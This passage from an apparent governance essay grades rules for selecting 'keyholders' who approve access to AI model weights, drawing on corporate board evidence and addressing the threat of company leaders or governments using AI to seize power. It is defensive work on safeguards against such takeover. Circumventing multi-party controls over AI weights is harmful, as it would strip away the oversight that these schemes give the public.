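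The argument about adoption is the hardest to answer. Keyholders the leaders helped choose may be better than none, especially if their loyalty to those leaders is only partial. Davidson and colleagues point out that people who don't yet know who will be in a position to seize power all have a reason to want safeguards. A chief executive might accept strict rules today to bind a successor or a rival. This is a good reason to agree on the selection rules before anyone knows which request they will block.

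### Which selection rules have evidence behind them

The grades below apply to the evidence from boards. For keyholders, all of it is indirect.

| Selection rule | Grade | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the leaders proposes keyholders and decides whether they stay | Moderate | Boards dismissed more poor performers after listing rules removed management from nominations |
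| Limit how many keyholders joined under the current leader | Moderate | Results on pay, fraud and directors' deaths mostly agree, but joining dates don't show who chose whom |
| Exclude the leader's close friends | Moderate | An experiment shows that friendship causes leniency, though in a hypothetical case |
| Check for indirect ties, such as shared contacts | Weak | The evidence is thin, and well-connected chief executives may differ in other ways |
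| Record who proposed each keyholder | Weak as a remedy | Shareholders oppose management's candidates somewhat more often, which is only indirect evidence on monitoring |
| Don't rely on disclosure alone | Weak to moderate | In one small experiment, disclosing a friendship seemed to increase favoritism |
| Don't rely on a search firm alone | Weak | Two studies of search firms reached conflicting conclusions |

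**Someone other than the company's leaders should propose keyholders.** Guo and Masulis's results are the best reason for this rule, but they can't separate the effect of the power to propose directors from that of the power to renew them, so a keyholder scheme should take both powers away from the leaders. A single fixed term would remove the hope of renewal, and a ban on later jobs at the company would remove another reward the leaders could offer. Someone must still be able to remove a keyholder who abuses the role. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that access to an AI system's shutdown controls should be revocable if someone suspects abuse. The same reasoning applies to keys, but the leaders shouldn't hold the power to revoke them.

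An outside proposer may not be neutral. Activist directors seem to serve the funds that nominated them. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people who might seize power with AI, and a government that chose three of five keyholders could unlock the weights by itself. Five different bodies could each propose one keyholder, so that no sponsor gets close to the threshold. They should be bodies that the company doesn't pay. An Illinois law will require large AI developers to commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor hired by the company under this law would have a reason to propose people the company likes.

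**Counting appointments.** In a three-of-five scheme, the number of keyholders appointed under the current leader should never reach three, even if all of them seem independent. A limit of one is much safer than a limit of two, because it lowers the worst case in the separate-judgment example from 27.1% to 5.2%. If the founder still runs the company, every keyholder would count toward the limit, so it makes more sense to count only those whom the founder proposed or could have blocked.

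The rules also have to cover vacancies. If the threshold stays at three approvals, an empty seat makes access harder, which is the safer outcome. If the threshold falls with the number of keyholders, a leader could gain by leaving independent keyholders' seats empty. The leader shouldn't be able to add seats either.

A close friend of the leader shouldn't hold a key. Banning everyone who shares a close contact with the leader would exclude too many qualified candidates, so limiting the number of such keyholders would be more practical. A limit would also reduce the risk that all the keyholders make the same mistake.

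A record of who proposed each keyholder won't make anyone stricter by itself, but nobody can enforce a limit on the leader's candidates without one. Most companies ignore the SEC's rule on naming who recommended a director, so a duty to disclose with no penalty isn't enough. It would be better to issue no key until the record is complete. The record should include anyone who suggested the name informally, since a leader could otherwise have somebody else propose it.

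**Disclosure and search firms.** A keyholder who turns out to be a friend of the leader should step aside rather than just disclose the friendship, because disclosure would still let the friend's approval count. The request should still need three approvals from the other keyholders. Nobody has tested this rule on boards or keyholders, but it doesn't rely on the friend being impartial. A search firm can help find candidates, as long as the outside body hires and pays it. A firm that also recruits executives for the AI company would have the same reason to please the company's leaders as firms that recruit directors have.
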